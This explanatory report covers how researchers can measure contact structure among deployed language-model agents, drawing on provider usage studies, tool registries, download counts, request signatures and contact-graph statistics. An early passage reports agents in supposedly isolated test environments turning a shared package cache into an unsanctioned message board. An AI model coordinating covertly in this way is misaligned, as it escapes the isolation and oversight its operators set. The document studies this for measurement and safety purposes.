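# Data sources for measuring contact structure among deployed language-model agents

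## Deciding what counts as an agent and a contact

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with tools that let it act. It can run code, search the web, edit files, send email or message another agent. Companies and individuals now run large numbers of agents, and these affect one another because one agent may read what another has written and act on it. The contact structure of the agent population is the pattern of which agents can reach which others in this way. It affects how far a mistake, a false claim or a malicious instruction can spread from one agent. No public dataset records this structure for the whole population, so researchers have to measure it from partial sources, such as model companies' usage data, tool directories, organisations' logs, public platforms and simulations.

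Some contacts happen through systems that nobody designed for communication, so a diagram of the intended communication channels would leave them out. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI test environments that were supposed to be isolated from one another noticed each other's traces in a shared cache of software packages and turned the cache into a message board. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem et al., 2026) cites an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR that counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board within a week.

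### Agents and the routes between them

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, calls existing definitions nebulous and instead counts a system as an agent if it works with little supervision, pursues complex goals, changes its surroundings through tools and handles a range of tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more loosely, as any AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. The looser definition is better for measuring contacts. A bot that only copies bug reports from one place to another would not qualify for the Index, because it doesn't handle a range of tasks, but it can pass on a bad instruction as well as a general assistant can.

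A contact is an event or a shared resource through which one agent's output can reach another agent's input. It can be a direct message, or it can go through something that several agents read from or write to, such as a tool server, an inbox, a document store or a web page. A tool server is a program that offers agents functions such as "search the catalogue" or "open a support ticket", most often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Whether a tool server puts its users in contact depends on what it stores. A ticket tracker does, because it stores what each agent writes and lets the others read it. A currency converter may answer thousands of agents without passing anything between them.

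The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) counts memory, knowledge bases, verifiers and even human support as shared resources. People do carry text between agents, by pasting one agent's summary into another's chat window, and a log will usually record that as human input. It can also be hard to tell a message from a shared resource. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a university laboratory where six agents sent each other messages by leaving structured files. Those files fit either label, so researchers have to choose one and report their choice.

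### One office, many graphs

Take a small office with an email agent, which reads customers' mail, a coding agent, which repairs the office's software, and one shared document. Their work goes like this:

- On Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday mornings the email agent adds a batch of bug reports to the end of the document. Each afternoon the coding agent reads the whole document.
- On Thursday the coding agent adds a note that it has fixed the bugs.
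- On the following Monday the email agent reads the note and replies to the customers.

The office has also set up a message channel between the two agents, but neither has used it. Both run under the same account with a model provider, and each starts a new session each day it works.

A contact graph is a network whose nodes are agents and whose links are contacts within a stated time window. Even two agents and one document give several different contact graphs, depending on choices researchers must make before collecting data.

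The first step is to choose the unit that counts as an agent, because the numbers of agents and contacts depend on it. If the unit is the account, the office is a single node. If it is the deployment, meaning an agent as the office set it up, with its own instructions and tools, there are two nodes and one link. If it is the session, the first week alone has seven nodes (three email sessions and four coding sessions) and six links, because the coding agent's afternoon sessions read one, then two, then three mornings' worth of reports. The same events give an average of 1 contact per deployment and about 1.7 per session, so a figure for "contacts per agent" can't be compared with others unless it states the unit. Often the available data determine the unit, since a forum lists accounts and a payment ledger lists wallets.

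Links from an agent to itself also need a rule. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) mapped 626 agents on the Pilot Protocol, a network that gives agents addresses and encrypted channels. In the protocol's registry, 401 links ran from an agent to its own address. Without these self-links, the average agent has 5.01 links. The registry's own average is 6.29, which matches the link list if each self-link counts at both ends. A count of distinct other agents should exclude self-links because they don't connect an agent to any other, though they may matter for other purposes.

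With deployments as the unit, the next choice is whether to count contact through shared resources as well as direct contact. If only direct messages count, the two office agents have no contact. *Indirect interactions influence contact network structure and diffusion dynamics* points out the same mistake in epidemiology, where most models of spreading require both parties to be in the same place at the same time and so miss transmission through a place that one party visits after the other has left. The email agent writes in the morning and the coding agent reads in the afternoon, so a rule requiring both to be active in the same hour would miss their contact.

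If sharing a resource counts as contact, a graph can represent it in two ways. A shared document can be a node linked to each agent that uses it, which makes the graph bipartite, meaning that it has two kinds of node and links only between the kinds. Alternatively, the graph can leave out the document and link the agents that share it to each other. The choice matters little for two agents, but if thirty agents share the document, the first graph has 30 links and the second has 435, one for every pair, so each agent has 29 contacts. A single popular resource can therefore produce most of the links in an agent-to-agent graph. Storing the bipartite graph is safer because the agent-to-agent graph can be derived from it, but not the reverse.

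Contacts also have a direction. During the first week, text passes only from the email agent to the coding agent. A customer who hides a malicious instruction in a bug report can reach the coding agent, but a corrupted coding agent cannot influence the email agent until the following Monday. An undirected graph does not show this difference.

Links can also have a weight that measures the amount of contact. The link from the email agent to the coding agent has weight 3 if the weight counts afternoons on which the coding agent read the reports, and weight 6 if it counts batches read, including repeats. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) keeps the underlying events separate from the graph by giving every action its own node in a time-ordered record, so repeated exchanges between the same agents stay distinct. An analyst can build a graph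 from such a record under any rule for direction or weight, but cannot recover the record from the graph.

The office graph also changes with the time window. Extending the window from one week to eight days adds an arrow in the opposite direction. Stored text makes the date of a contact ambiguous, since the coding agent rereads on Tuesday afternoon what the email agent wrote on Monday. Dating a contact by when the agent reads the text solves this, because that is when the text reaches it.

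Phone records show that the choice of time window can strongly affect the measured contacts in a large population. Krings, Karsai and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of time window size and placement*, built contact graphs from over 170 million calls among 2.1 million customers of a Belgian operator, using a window that grew to six months. It took about 30 days to capture 90% of the customers in the final graph and about 149 days to capture 90% of its links, and the average number of contacts was still rising when the data ended. They conclude that no window length yields the true network. These figures do not carry over to agents that start and finish within minutes, because such agents have different time scales, but it is still sensible to compute the contact count for several windows and publish all of them.

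The remaining choice is whether to count possible or observed contacts. A possible contact is a route that is open whether or not anything has passed along it, like the unused message channel in the office. Calin's links are possible contacts, because each one records that two agents have agreed to accept traffic from each other, and the messages are encrypted. In the thirty-agent version of the office, access rights give 435 possible pairs. If only the email agent writes and all the others read, there are 29 observed contacts, all leading from the email agent.

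The gap between possible and actual contacts can be even wider. Abrahamsson and colleagues gave groups of four agents a shared store without telling them that anyone else used it, and counted a contact whenever an agent read an entry whose current value another agent had written. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at least one contact occurred in all 50 runs. When the researchers deleted "check your workspace again before submitting" from the instructions, contact occurred in only 1 of 50 runs, even though the possible contacts were the same.

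Even "observed" needs a definition, because a mail server logs whether a message was delivered, not whether it was read. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues, 2026) tested inboxes under heavy spam in simulated societies of up to 16,000 agents. Agents that read messages in order of arrival missed every genuine request, but a delivery log would have recorded a contact for each one. An agent can also read a message without being influenced by it. In one run by Abrahamsson and colleagues, two agents with unrelated sums happened to save their answers under the same name. One agent read the other's answer, 77, judged it incorrect and submitted its own, 52. That read still counts as a contact because the text reached the agent. *Revealing mechanisms of infectious disease spread through empirical contact networks* similarly defines a link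 as an interaction with the potential to transmit disease. How often contact changes behaviour is a separate quantity that takes an experiment to measure.

### Degree and the second moment

An agent's degree, written k, is the number of distinct agents with which it has contact. In a directed graph the in-degree counts incoming links and the out-degree outgoing ones, so in the office's first week the email agent has out-degree 1 and in-degree 0. The degree distribution P(k) is the share of agents that have each possible degree. Two averages summarise it:

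- the mean, ⟨k⟩ = Σ k·P(k);
- the second moment, ⟨k²⟩ = Σ k²·P(k), which is the average of the squared degree.

Squaring contact counts gives heavy weight to hubs, the few agents with far more contacts than most. Suppose that, of 1,000 agents, 990 have 4 contacts each and 10 have 200 each. The mean is 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 200 = 5.96, and the second moment is 0.99 × 16 + 0.01 × 40,000 = 415.84. The ten hubs contribute about a third of the mean and 96% of the second moment, so a dataset that misses them can estimate the mean fairly closely but badly underestimate the second moment. Dividing the second moment by the mean gives 69.8. On a randomly wired network, this is the average number of contacts of the agent at the end of a randomly chosen link. It far exceeds the mean of 5.96 because links lead disproportionately to hubs.

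In the simplest epidemic model on a random network, the spreading rate is the rate of transmission along a link divided by the rate of recovery. An infection, such as an instruction that agents copy onward, persists only if its spreading rate exceeds the mean number of contacts divided by the second moment of that number. This threshold is about 0.014 in this population. If every agent had exactly 5.96 contacts, it would be 0.168, nearly twelve times as high.

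The formula comes from the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014). According to *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010), the theory behind it is exact when links constantly reshuffle but can fail when they stay fixed. The formula also assumes that an agent's degree is unrelated to the degrees of its contacts. Ten hubs of this size don't fit that assumption well, because purely random wiring would put six or seven links between any two of them, and a contact graph allows only one. The 0.014 is best read as a benchmark for how much hubs matter, since it is a poor forecast for any real system.

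### Who can see which part

In the office, the model provider processes the text that the two agents read and write, and the company that hosts the document records who opened it. The office can see both the text and these records, but outsiders have no access to either. Access is divided the same way across the whole population.

Model providers see requests from many customers but cannot always tell which requests belong together. Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably group separate requests from its business customers' software into sessions, although it can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. It also sees no traffic to other companies' models.

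Tool operators see only part of an agent's activity, by design. Under the Model Context Protocol architecture, the full conversation stays with the application that runs the agent, and a server should not be able to see into other servers. The version released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also dropped the session identifier. Each request now carries the name and version of the calling software, which may be the same for thousands of separate agents. An operator that needs to link successive calls must issue its own reference or rely on logins.

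A deploying organisation can build a nearly complete contact graph of its own agents. Cuadros and Maiga reconstructed a twelve-minute incident step by step from interaction logs, command histories and the messages between agents. Public observers have the least complete view. Staufer and colleagues could list products but not running copies, and found that most of the 30 products do not disclose by default that they are AI. Researchers who run simulations record every contact, but only in a population they built themselves.

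| Observer | Units it can tell apart | Contacts it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Customer accounts; sessions in its own products | Text entering and leaving its own models | Traffic to other providers' models; often, which requests belong to the same agent |
| Tool operator | Logins and client programs | Reads and writes on its own server | Direct messages and activity on other servers |
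| Deploying organisation | Its own agents, by deployment or session | Messages, tool calls and file access that it logs | Where outside text came from and who reads what its agents send out |
| Public observer | Products, public accounts, wallets | Public posts, payments and listings | Private traffic; agents that do not disclose that they are AI |
| Simulator | Every simulated agent | Every contact in the simulation | The deployed population |

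## Using records held by model providers and receiving services

Model providers and receiving services each hold part of the data for a contact graph. A provider has records of its own models' activity in many places. A receiving service, meaning a website or tool server that agents reach with their tools, has records only of activity on that service, but they cover agents from many providers.

### What one request contains

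An agent usually needs many requests to finish one task. Its software calls the model, the model returns a tool request, and the software runs the tool and calls the model again with the result. Anthropic calls this cycle the agentic loop in its guides for developers.

Suppose that the coding agent in the office example has just opened the shared document. The provider's record of its next request would typically contain:

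- **The account** that pays for the request. In the office, both agents use the same one.
- **The system prompt**, which holds the office's standing instructions to the agent. If it mentions the email agent, it reveals an intended contact.
- **The tool definitions**, which list the tools the agent may use. These show possible contacts, including the message channel that neither agent has used.
- **The tool call** that opened the document, which shows that the agent used a shared resource and often gives the document's name.
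- **The returned text**, which here is the batch of bug reports. This is where the email agent's output reaches the coding agent's input.

Nothing in this record identifies the bug reports as another agent's work. If the email agent uses the same provider, the provider could in principle match the reports to that agent's tool call from that morning, which contains the same sentences. If it uses a different provider, neither company has both records. Matching text would also miss reports that someone had reworded in between, and would wrongly link two agents that had only read the same press release.

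Tool names can also be ambiguous. Thousands of customers may each define a tool called "read_document", and each tool may open a different set of files. The customer's software often runs the tool, in which case the provider sees the tool's name and result but may not see the address of the server behind it.

### Breadth and depth in Anthropic's study

For its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which customers' software reaches its models. Anthropic used its model Claude to score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and to classify whether a person was involved, based on the call, the system prompt and the conversation so far. It then grouped similar calls, because privacy constraints kept its researchers from inspecting the data by hand. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering,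 73% appeared to have a person in the loop and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

Anthropic used the study's other source, whole Claude Code sessions, to measure how long the agent worked before stopping. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The API sample covers thousands of customers, but its calls are not linked to one another, and nobody can count an agent's distinct contacts from a single call. A Claude Code session contains all the calls that one agent made, so Anthropic could count the distinct resources the agent used, but almost all of these sessions are software work. The study counts sending messages to other agents among the actions that make a system an agent, but it does not report how many of the sampled calls did this.

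Model providers lack a reliable way to link API requests into sessions, and Anthropic wants companies to develop one together that protects privacy. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, with around ten actions per turn. A similar session run through the API could leave about forty tool calls that can't be reliably linked.

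A request usually repeats the conversation so far, so if one request begins with the full text of an earlier one, it probably continues the same session. But software often condenses long conversations to save space, and an agent that starts helper agents may give each of them a new conversation. Matching requests by their opening text is therefore likely to fail in long runs with several agents, which are the most important runs for a contact study.

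Sampling by tool call creates a further bias, because it over-represents agents that make many calls. Suppose 900 agents make 10 calls a day and have 2 contacts each, while 100 agents make 1,000 calls a day and have 20 contacts each. The true mean is 3.8 contacts per agent. About 92% of randomly sampled calls would come from the 100 busier agents, so averaging over calls would give 18.5. An analyst can correct this by dividing each call's weight by the number of calls its agent made, but that number is unknown unless the provider can tell which calls came from the same agent. Anthropic knows which account made each call, so it could at least make the correction for accounts.

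The study also could not separate real use from testing. Several of the riskiest clusters looked like security evaluations, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place. Mistaking tests for real use could seriously distort a contact graph. For example, a developer who tests a thousand agents against one mock inbox would create a hub that doesn't exist in the deployed population.

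Finally, an agent's activity can be split between providers. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued, 9 let users choose among models from different companies. If an agent used models from several companies, each provider would see only part of its activity and undercount its contacts.

### What other usage reports publish

OpenRouter avoids part of this problem because it gives developers access to more than 300 models from over 60 providers through one interface, so it can follow a customer who switches between them. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed its records of billions of requests, covering over 100 trillion tokens (the pieces of words in which model use is counted). They had the time, model, token counts and technical details of each request but not its text, so for subject matter they relied on category labels that OpenRouter had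 assigned to about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had agreed to this.

These records separate possible contact from observed contact. One field shows whether a request offered the model any tools, and another shows whether the model's answer ended in a tool call. The study reports only the second, as a share of tokens, because OpenRouter did not start recording the first until September 2025. Neither field identifies the tool. Even direct access to OpenRouter's records may not help much. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) obtained a 90-day export of token logs but could use it only to compare general usage with its own experiments.

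OpenRouter's website lists the applications that use the most tokens on each model, except those that opt out. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used these lists to study which models each application relies on. The lists give a bipartite graph of applications and models, but this isn't a contact graph, because two applications can call the same model without reading each other's text.

Perplexity has come closest to publishing contact data. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied Comet, the company's web browser, which has a built-in agent that can take control of pages and act in other applications. They took 100,000 users of the agent, classified all the tasks those users had given it between July and October 2025, and published the share that went to each website:

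| Where the agent worked | Share of agentic queries |
|---|---|
| Google Docs, Sheets, Slides and Forms | 11.97% |
| All email services together | 11.23% |
| LinkedIn | 9.42% |
| YouTube | 7.03% |
| Amazon | 3.46% |

These five account for 43% of queries, and the top 16 for 64%. Based on the full list, the chance that two randomly chosen queries went to the same entry is about 5%. This figure does not measure the chance of contact between agents, for two reasons. First, the shares are of queries, so a hundred visits to LinkedIn could come from a hundred agents or from one. Second, a website is usually too large a unit to be the shared resource. Two agents on Google Docs are in contact only if they open the same document, which most pairs will never do.

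The sample also leaves out traffic that matters for measuring contacts. Yang and colleagues excluded business customers, whose agents are more likely to work on the same files as coworkers' agents. To make the user's intent easier to classify, they also dropped the rare queries that triggered more than one call to a browser, tool server or other application. These could include queries that read from one place and write to another.

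The researchers could still have measured degree. They had an internal number for each user, all of that user's agentic queries (apart from these exclusions) and the website for each query. Counting the distinct websites per user would have given the degree distribution on the user side of a graph linking users to websites. They published the shares instead, which answered their question about what people use agents for.

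OpenAI has published a distribution of agents per user, which could be mistaken for a degree distribution. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. They recorded the highest number of agents each user ran at once in the week before June 11, 2026, counting only overlaps of more than 30 seconds. About 64% of individual users and 67% of users in organisations never ran more than one agent at a time, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI's own staff. Nearly 29% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more at once.

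Each of these agents works in a largely independent workspace, so running five at once does not put them in contact. They may still affect one another if they edit the same files or if the user copies text between them, but the study did not measure either. The figures do show that an account can be a poor proxy for a single agent, at least among heavy users.

Johnston and colleagues also measured the use of skills, reusable sets of instructions that users can share. The share of active users who invoked at least one skill in a week rose from 5.4% at the start of March to 26.6% in June. Agents can come into contact when one loads a skill that another wrote. Measuring this contact would require OpenAI to publish how many users load each skill and who wrote it, but the study gives only the share of users for each broad type of skill.

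Only Anthropic's June report has a category that refers to other agents. It sorted about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people into nine categories by main activity, one of which is orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines. Orchestration and testing code together made up 5% of sessions. Contact between agents could be more common than this figure, because a session spent building software counts as building even if helper agents did half the work. The report also excludes non-interactive use, where programs start Claude Code without a person at the keyboard. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity, and it is a natural place to look for agents that start or feed other agents.

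None of these reports gives the number of contacts per agent. They publish task categories, token shares and, in Perplexity's case, data on one side of a set of links, aggregated so that individual identities are lost.

### Recognising agents from the receiving side

A website or tool server can observe both the writing and the reading of the same page, which a single model provider often cannot. If visitor A posts a comment on Monday and visitor B opens it on Tuesday, the site's log contains the whole contact, whichever companies' models A and B run on. However, it is difficult to know whether A and B are agents.

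Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 products they studied publish both their network addresses and a stable user-agent string, the label that software sends to a website to identify itself. Six products send a label like the Chrome browser's and connect from residential or local addresses, so their visits resemble a person's. These figures count products at the end of 2025 rather than traffic, and one popular product that looks like Chrome could make more visits than several smaller, identifiable products combined.

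Amazon, which is fifth on the list of places where Comet's agent works, threatened Perplexity with legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity could therefore publish a figure that Amazon may have had no reliable way to compute from its own logs.

A signature on each request would be harder to fake than a label. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a method that engineers at Cloudflare and Google are developing through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. An agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one at a standard web address, and keeps the other secret, using it to sign each request. The receiving website looks up the published key and uses it to check the signature.

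Adoption of request signing has grown during 2026. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the Index that signed its requests. According to the security vendor CHEQ, Shopify announced in May that it signs requests from its bots and agents, and Google began signing for its bots and crawlers in June. The method was still a draft in September, so details may change.

Signatures identify the operator, so they give researchers only limited help in counting agents. An earlier version of the standard, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2025), required each signature to cover the website's address, the times at which the signature was made and expires, an identifier for the key and a fixed tag. None of these distinguishes one agent or user from another. If a company signs everything with one key, a site cannot tell from the signatures whether ten thousand agents visited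 once each or one agent visited ten thousand times. A company could give each agent its own key, which would let sites count agents but would also make every agent traceable from site to site.

The firms that check signatures may end up with better data than the websites. The explainer *web-bot-auth* lists Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services and Vercel as already checking signatures. All three handle traffic for many sites, so they could count how many different sites each signing operator's agents reach, which no single site can do.

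If an agent doesn't sign, a site can try to identify it by its behaviour. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested browsing agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity on online surveys in February 2026 and found that they enter answers in distinctive ways. *FP-Agent* (2026) applies fingerprinting, the identification of software from its technical and behavioural traits, to seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Comet. Fingerprints like these are better for distinguishing products than for distinguishing copies of the same product, and they may go out of date when a developer changes how its agent types or clicks.

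Logins separate individual visitors better, and a site that requires them can count distinct accounts exactly. But an agent built into a browser may act through its user's account, in which case the site's operator can't tell whether the user or the agent wrote a given comment.

### What a provider could count and publish

Providers could publish much more useful figures without releasing any text. The most practical is probably the number of distinct accounts per tool server. Anthropic already does a similar calculation, since its autonomy study drops any cluster with too few distinct customers. The same count with tool servers in place of clusters would go as follows:

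1. For every tool call in a 30-day window, record the account and the tool server.
2. Remove repeats, so that an account that calls a server 5,000 times counts once.
3. Count the accounts for each server and the servers for each account.
4. Publish both distributions in bands, for example the number of servers with 100 to 999 accounts.

The provider should run this on all calls, because a sample would miss many of the accounts that use a server only once or twice. It would also have to determine which calls go to the same server, which is easiest for well-known public servers and may be impossible for private ones. The counts would leave out customers whose contracts forbid the provider from keeping their requests, and the provider would have to withhold counts for small groups.

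The figures would be much more informative if they separated accounts that called a server's tools from accounts that were only offered them, a distinction OpenRouter already records for tools in general. It would also help to know whether the server stores what agents write and shows it to other customers, because sharing a server creates no contact between agents otherwise. Without this information, a reader could mistake the most popular servers for the largest hubs.

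Adding counts from different providers could overstate the number of distinct customers, because some may have accounts with more than one provider. If one provider reports 400 accounts for a server and another reports 300, the number of distinct customers is between 400 and 700. This range is wide, but nobody outside the providers can currently bound the number.

Accounts would still be a crude unit, because one account can run a single agent or thousands. Providers could invite customers to attach an arbitrary identifier to each agent's requests. Offering a usage breakdown for each agent would give customers some reason to agree. For those who agreed, the provider could then count agents per server and check how inaccurate the account figures are.

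Until providers publish such records, outsiders have to estimate a tool server's use from its downloads. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected download counts for 3,854 MCP servers but could not observe whether any agent called the downloaded tools.

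## Using tool registries, download counts and published agent listings

Public directories show which tool servers developers have published, and download counts give a rough idea of which ones people have installed. It is much harder to tell from outside which ones agents use, and many servers are never installed, or are installed but never called. Researchers still use these sources because they are public and include tools for agents from every model provider.

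### How a download count arises

Tool servers that run on a user's own computer usually come from one of two public package registries, npm for JavaScript and the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python. Suppose that the office wants its coding agent to open support tickets and picks a ticket server from npm. The download count arises like this:

1. The developer uploads a version of the server to npm, which stores it as one compressed file.
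2. The office adds a line to the agent's settings, telling the agent's software to start the ticket server with npx, a command that fetches an npm package and runs it.
3. The first time the agent starts, the computer has no copy of the server, so npx requests the file from npm.
4. npm sends the file and logs a successful response.
5. npm adds up the successful responses for each package and publishes the total as its download count.

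Once the file is on the computer, the agent can open thousands of tickets without adding to npm's download count. Restarting the agent usually doesn't add to the count either, because npx finds the file in the computer's cache of earlier downloads.

npm's download count also includes files sent to automated build systems, to mirrors (servers that keep their own copies of packages) and to robots that download every package for analysis, according to *numeric precision matters*, npm's 2014 explanation of the figures. It recommends treating the figures as a rough guide to popularity, not as a number of users.

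PyPI's download counts come from logs that the registry streams into a public table researchers can query, as PyPI's *BigQuery Datasets* explains. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls the counts "highly inaccurate", which is partly why PyPI does not show them on its own pages. One reason for the inaccuracy is that pip, the standard Python installer, keeps a cache, so repeat installs may not be counted.

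The number of downloads per agent can therefore be almost anything. Suppose that these five groups use the ticket server in the same month, and that the developer also runs a copy online for anyone who prefers not to install it:

| Setup | Agents | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| An agent on a laptop that already has the file | 1 | 0 |
| An agent that gets a fresh virtual machine (a disposable simulated computer) for each of 200 tasks | 1 | 200 |
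| An automated build that installs the server on 50 clean machines to test other software | 0 | 50 |
| A company whose agents install the server from a private mirror | 500 | 1 |
| Agents that connect to the developer's online copy | 10,000 | 0 |

Together they have 10,502 agents and 251 downloads, and a single agent accounts for 200 of those downloads.

Download counts also depend on how often a developer releases new versions. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, point out that npx fetches the newest version of a server every time it runs if the settings specify "latest". An agent that restarts every morning could download a server thirty times a month if the server's developer releases a version every day, but only once if the developer has stopped making changes.

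Download counts are least informative for obscure servers. According to PyPI Stats, a website that reports PyPI downloads, mirrors probably cause undercounts for popular packages and overcounts for rare ones. Each mirror that copies everything adds a download to every package. These extra downloads are negligible for a server with a million downloads but could be a large part of the count for a server with twenty. In 2014 npm said that dozens of outside servers copied each new package immediately. A tool server with a few dozen downloads may therefore have no users.

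### Stein's study of downloads

Stein used these counts to estimate which tools agents use. Stein first collected repositories from the code-sharing site GitHub that had at least one star (a user's bookmark) and mentioned "mcp server", then added servers from Smithery, a directory that also hosts some of the servers it lists. This gave 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates, servers with no stars, servers that did not clearly describe their tools, and entries that a language model judged not to be MCP servers. That left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

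Only 3,854 of these servers, about 20%, could be matched to download counts on npm or PyPI. They offer 42,498 of the tools. The other servers may still have users, since agents can reach a server online or run it from its source code. The matched servers had 78 million downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, an average of about 20,000 each. Dividing by all 19,388 servers would lower the average to about 4,000, but would treat every unmatched server as if it had no users.

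Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Agent use probably grew a great deal, but not necessarily 175-fold, because a shift towards running agents on disposable machines would also raise downloads.

A few MCP servers receive most of the downloads. The 13 most downloaded servers on npm account for 79.3% of npm's MCP downloads, and the top 13 on PyPI account for 42.9% of PyPI's. Official servers, those published by registered companies such as PayPal and GitHub, received 45 million of the 78 million downloads (58%) but offer only about 5% of the tools.

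Contact between agents that use the same server depends on what their copies of it connect to. Each person who downloads a server runs a separate copy, and the copies don't pass text to one another, so the most downloaded servers are not necessarily the hubs of the contact graph. Two agents with their own copies of GitHub's server are in contact if one reads a bug report that the other wrote on GitHub. Microsoft's Playwright server lets an agent control a web browser, so agents that use it could be in contact on any website or have no contact at all.

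Who could supply better data also depends on the type of server. Calls made through GitHub's server arrive at GitHub, which can count the accounts behind them. A browser server sends traffic to whatever sites the agents visit, so its publisher may have no record of where they went. General-purpose servers like this rose from 41% to 50% of downloads during the study, so a server's name became a poorer guide to what its users share.

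Stein also sorted the tools by whether they read information, analyse it or change something. Tools that change something made up 36% of all tools but 65% of downloads. These tools are relevant to contact because an agent must be able to write to a shared resource to pass anything on through it. But the category includes tools that edit a file on one laptop as well as tools that post to a public forum. The download shares also count each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has one tool for writing messages and nine for reading them, the data can't show whether any agent has ever written a message.

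Public code can reveal new kinds of tools early. Stein's data include an unofficial Google Calendar server from December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built calendar tools into their own products. The number of servers able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. However, agents increasingly write tools themselves. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% to 62% over the same period, and Stein expects monitoring public code to stop working if agents start building tools privately as they need them.

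### Checking downloads against recorded use

Smithery publishes how many times agents have used the servers it lists, including servers that run online and have no downloads. Stein found that tools for software development and other IT work made up 90% of npm and PyPI downloads and 80% of uses on Smithery. Stein concludes that the download data lean slightly towards developers.

The skew may be larger than that. In a table in the study's appendix, IT accounts for 65% of server uses on Smithery, or 75% when the uses are spread across each server's tools. The gap in the same table is much bigger for scientific research and technical analysis, which accounts for 23% of server uses on Smithery but 3% of downloads.

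The comparison supports one fairly weak claim, that IT work dominates both installation and use. It doesn't validate the ranking of individual servers, because two sources can show the same share of IT tools but differ on which ones are most popular. A better test would check whether, among the servers that appear in both sources, the most downloaded are also the most used.

Comparing download counts with Smithery's use counts does not validate any estimate of the number of agents, because one busy agent can produce thousands of uses. The periods also differ. The Smithery figures cover January to August 2025, and most of the downloads came later. Both sources largely miss people who get a ready-made connector inside a chatbot, and those people may not resemble the ones who find their tools through Smithery.

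### How the choice of registry changes the population

The official MCP registry lets anyone publish a server under a name that an agent's software can look up. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) copied the entire registry in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records. A record can hold a description, the package to install and the web address of an online copy. No record lists the server's tools, because the format has no field for them.

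Kraishan could recover tool definitions only from source code, and found them in 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories whose code was available. The missing definitions are a serious gap for a contact study, because tool definitions show whether a server lets one agent read what another has written.

A registry name can also point to different hosts at different times. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 had moved their online address to a different host but kept the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine. Even so, two agents that used the same name in different months may have reached different machines, so a study should record the address along with the name.

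Many published servers do not run. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, took the registry's 7,258 active npm packages that run on a user's own machine, drew 400 at random, and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying a password. The results were:

- 195 (48.8%) started and answered correctly.
- 150 (37.5%) failed to start or respond.
- 53 (13.3%) needed credentials, such as a password or an access key.
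- 2 (0.5%) were no longer available.

With 400 draws, the margin of error on the 48.8% is about five percentage points. The figure is a lower bound on the share that can work, because some servers might have started on a second attempt and the 53 that need credentials may work for paying customers. When Afsar ran the same test on 24 well-known servers chosen by hand, 16 (66.7%) started. Researchers who begin with popular servers will therefore overestimate how many published servers work.

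The experiment also shows how packages can be downloaded without being used. Afsar fetched the packages with npx, so under npm's counting rule the test would normally have added a download for each available package, including those that never started.

On 22 August 2026, 49.7% of the registry's servers were available only online, up from 42.6% on 14 July, and these servers can't have download counts. They may be the most important ones for measuring contact, because many agents connect to the same running service. Some online servers are also short-lived. Afsar cites an audit of servers on the public internet in which 41.6% of those confirmed had disappeared within three days.

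Many entries in commercial directories are dead. For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected listings from six marketplaces between July and September 2025. After merging duplicates, they had 16,950 servers and judged only 8,060 (47.6%) valid. They rejected empty placeholders, unmodified copies of other projects, templates and abandoned code. In a manual check of 500 entries, their filter identified invalid servers with 93.5% accuracy.

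The share of valid listings ranged from 26.4% on MCP Market to about 75% on Cursor Directory. Most projects appeared in only one marketplace, though the study gives two figures for the share listed in more than one, 32.3% and 41.9%. A researcher who used a single directory would therefore miss many valid servers and include many invalid ones.

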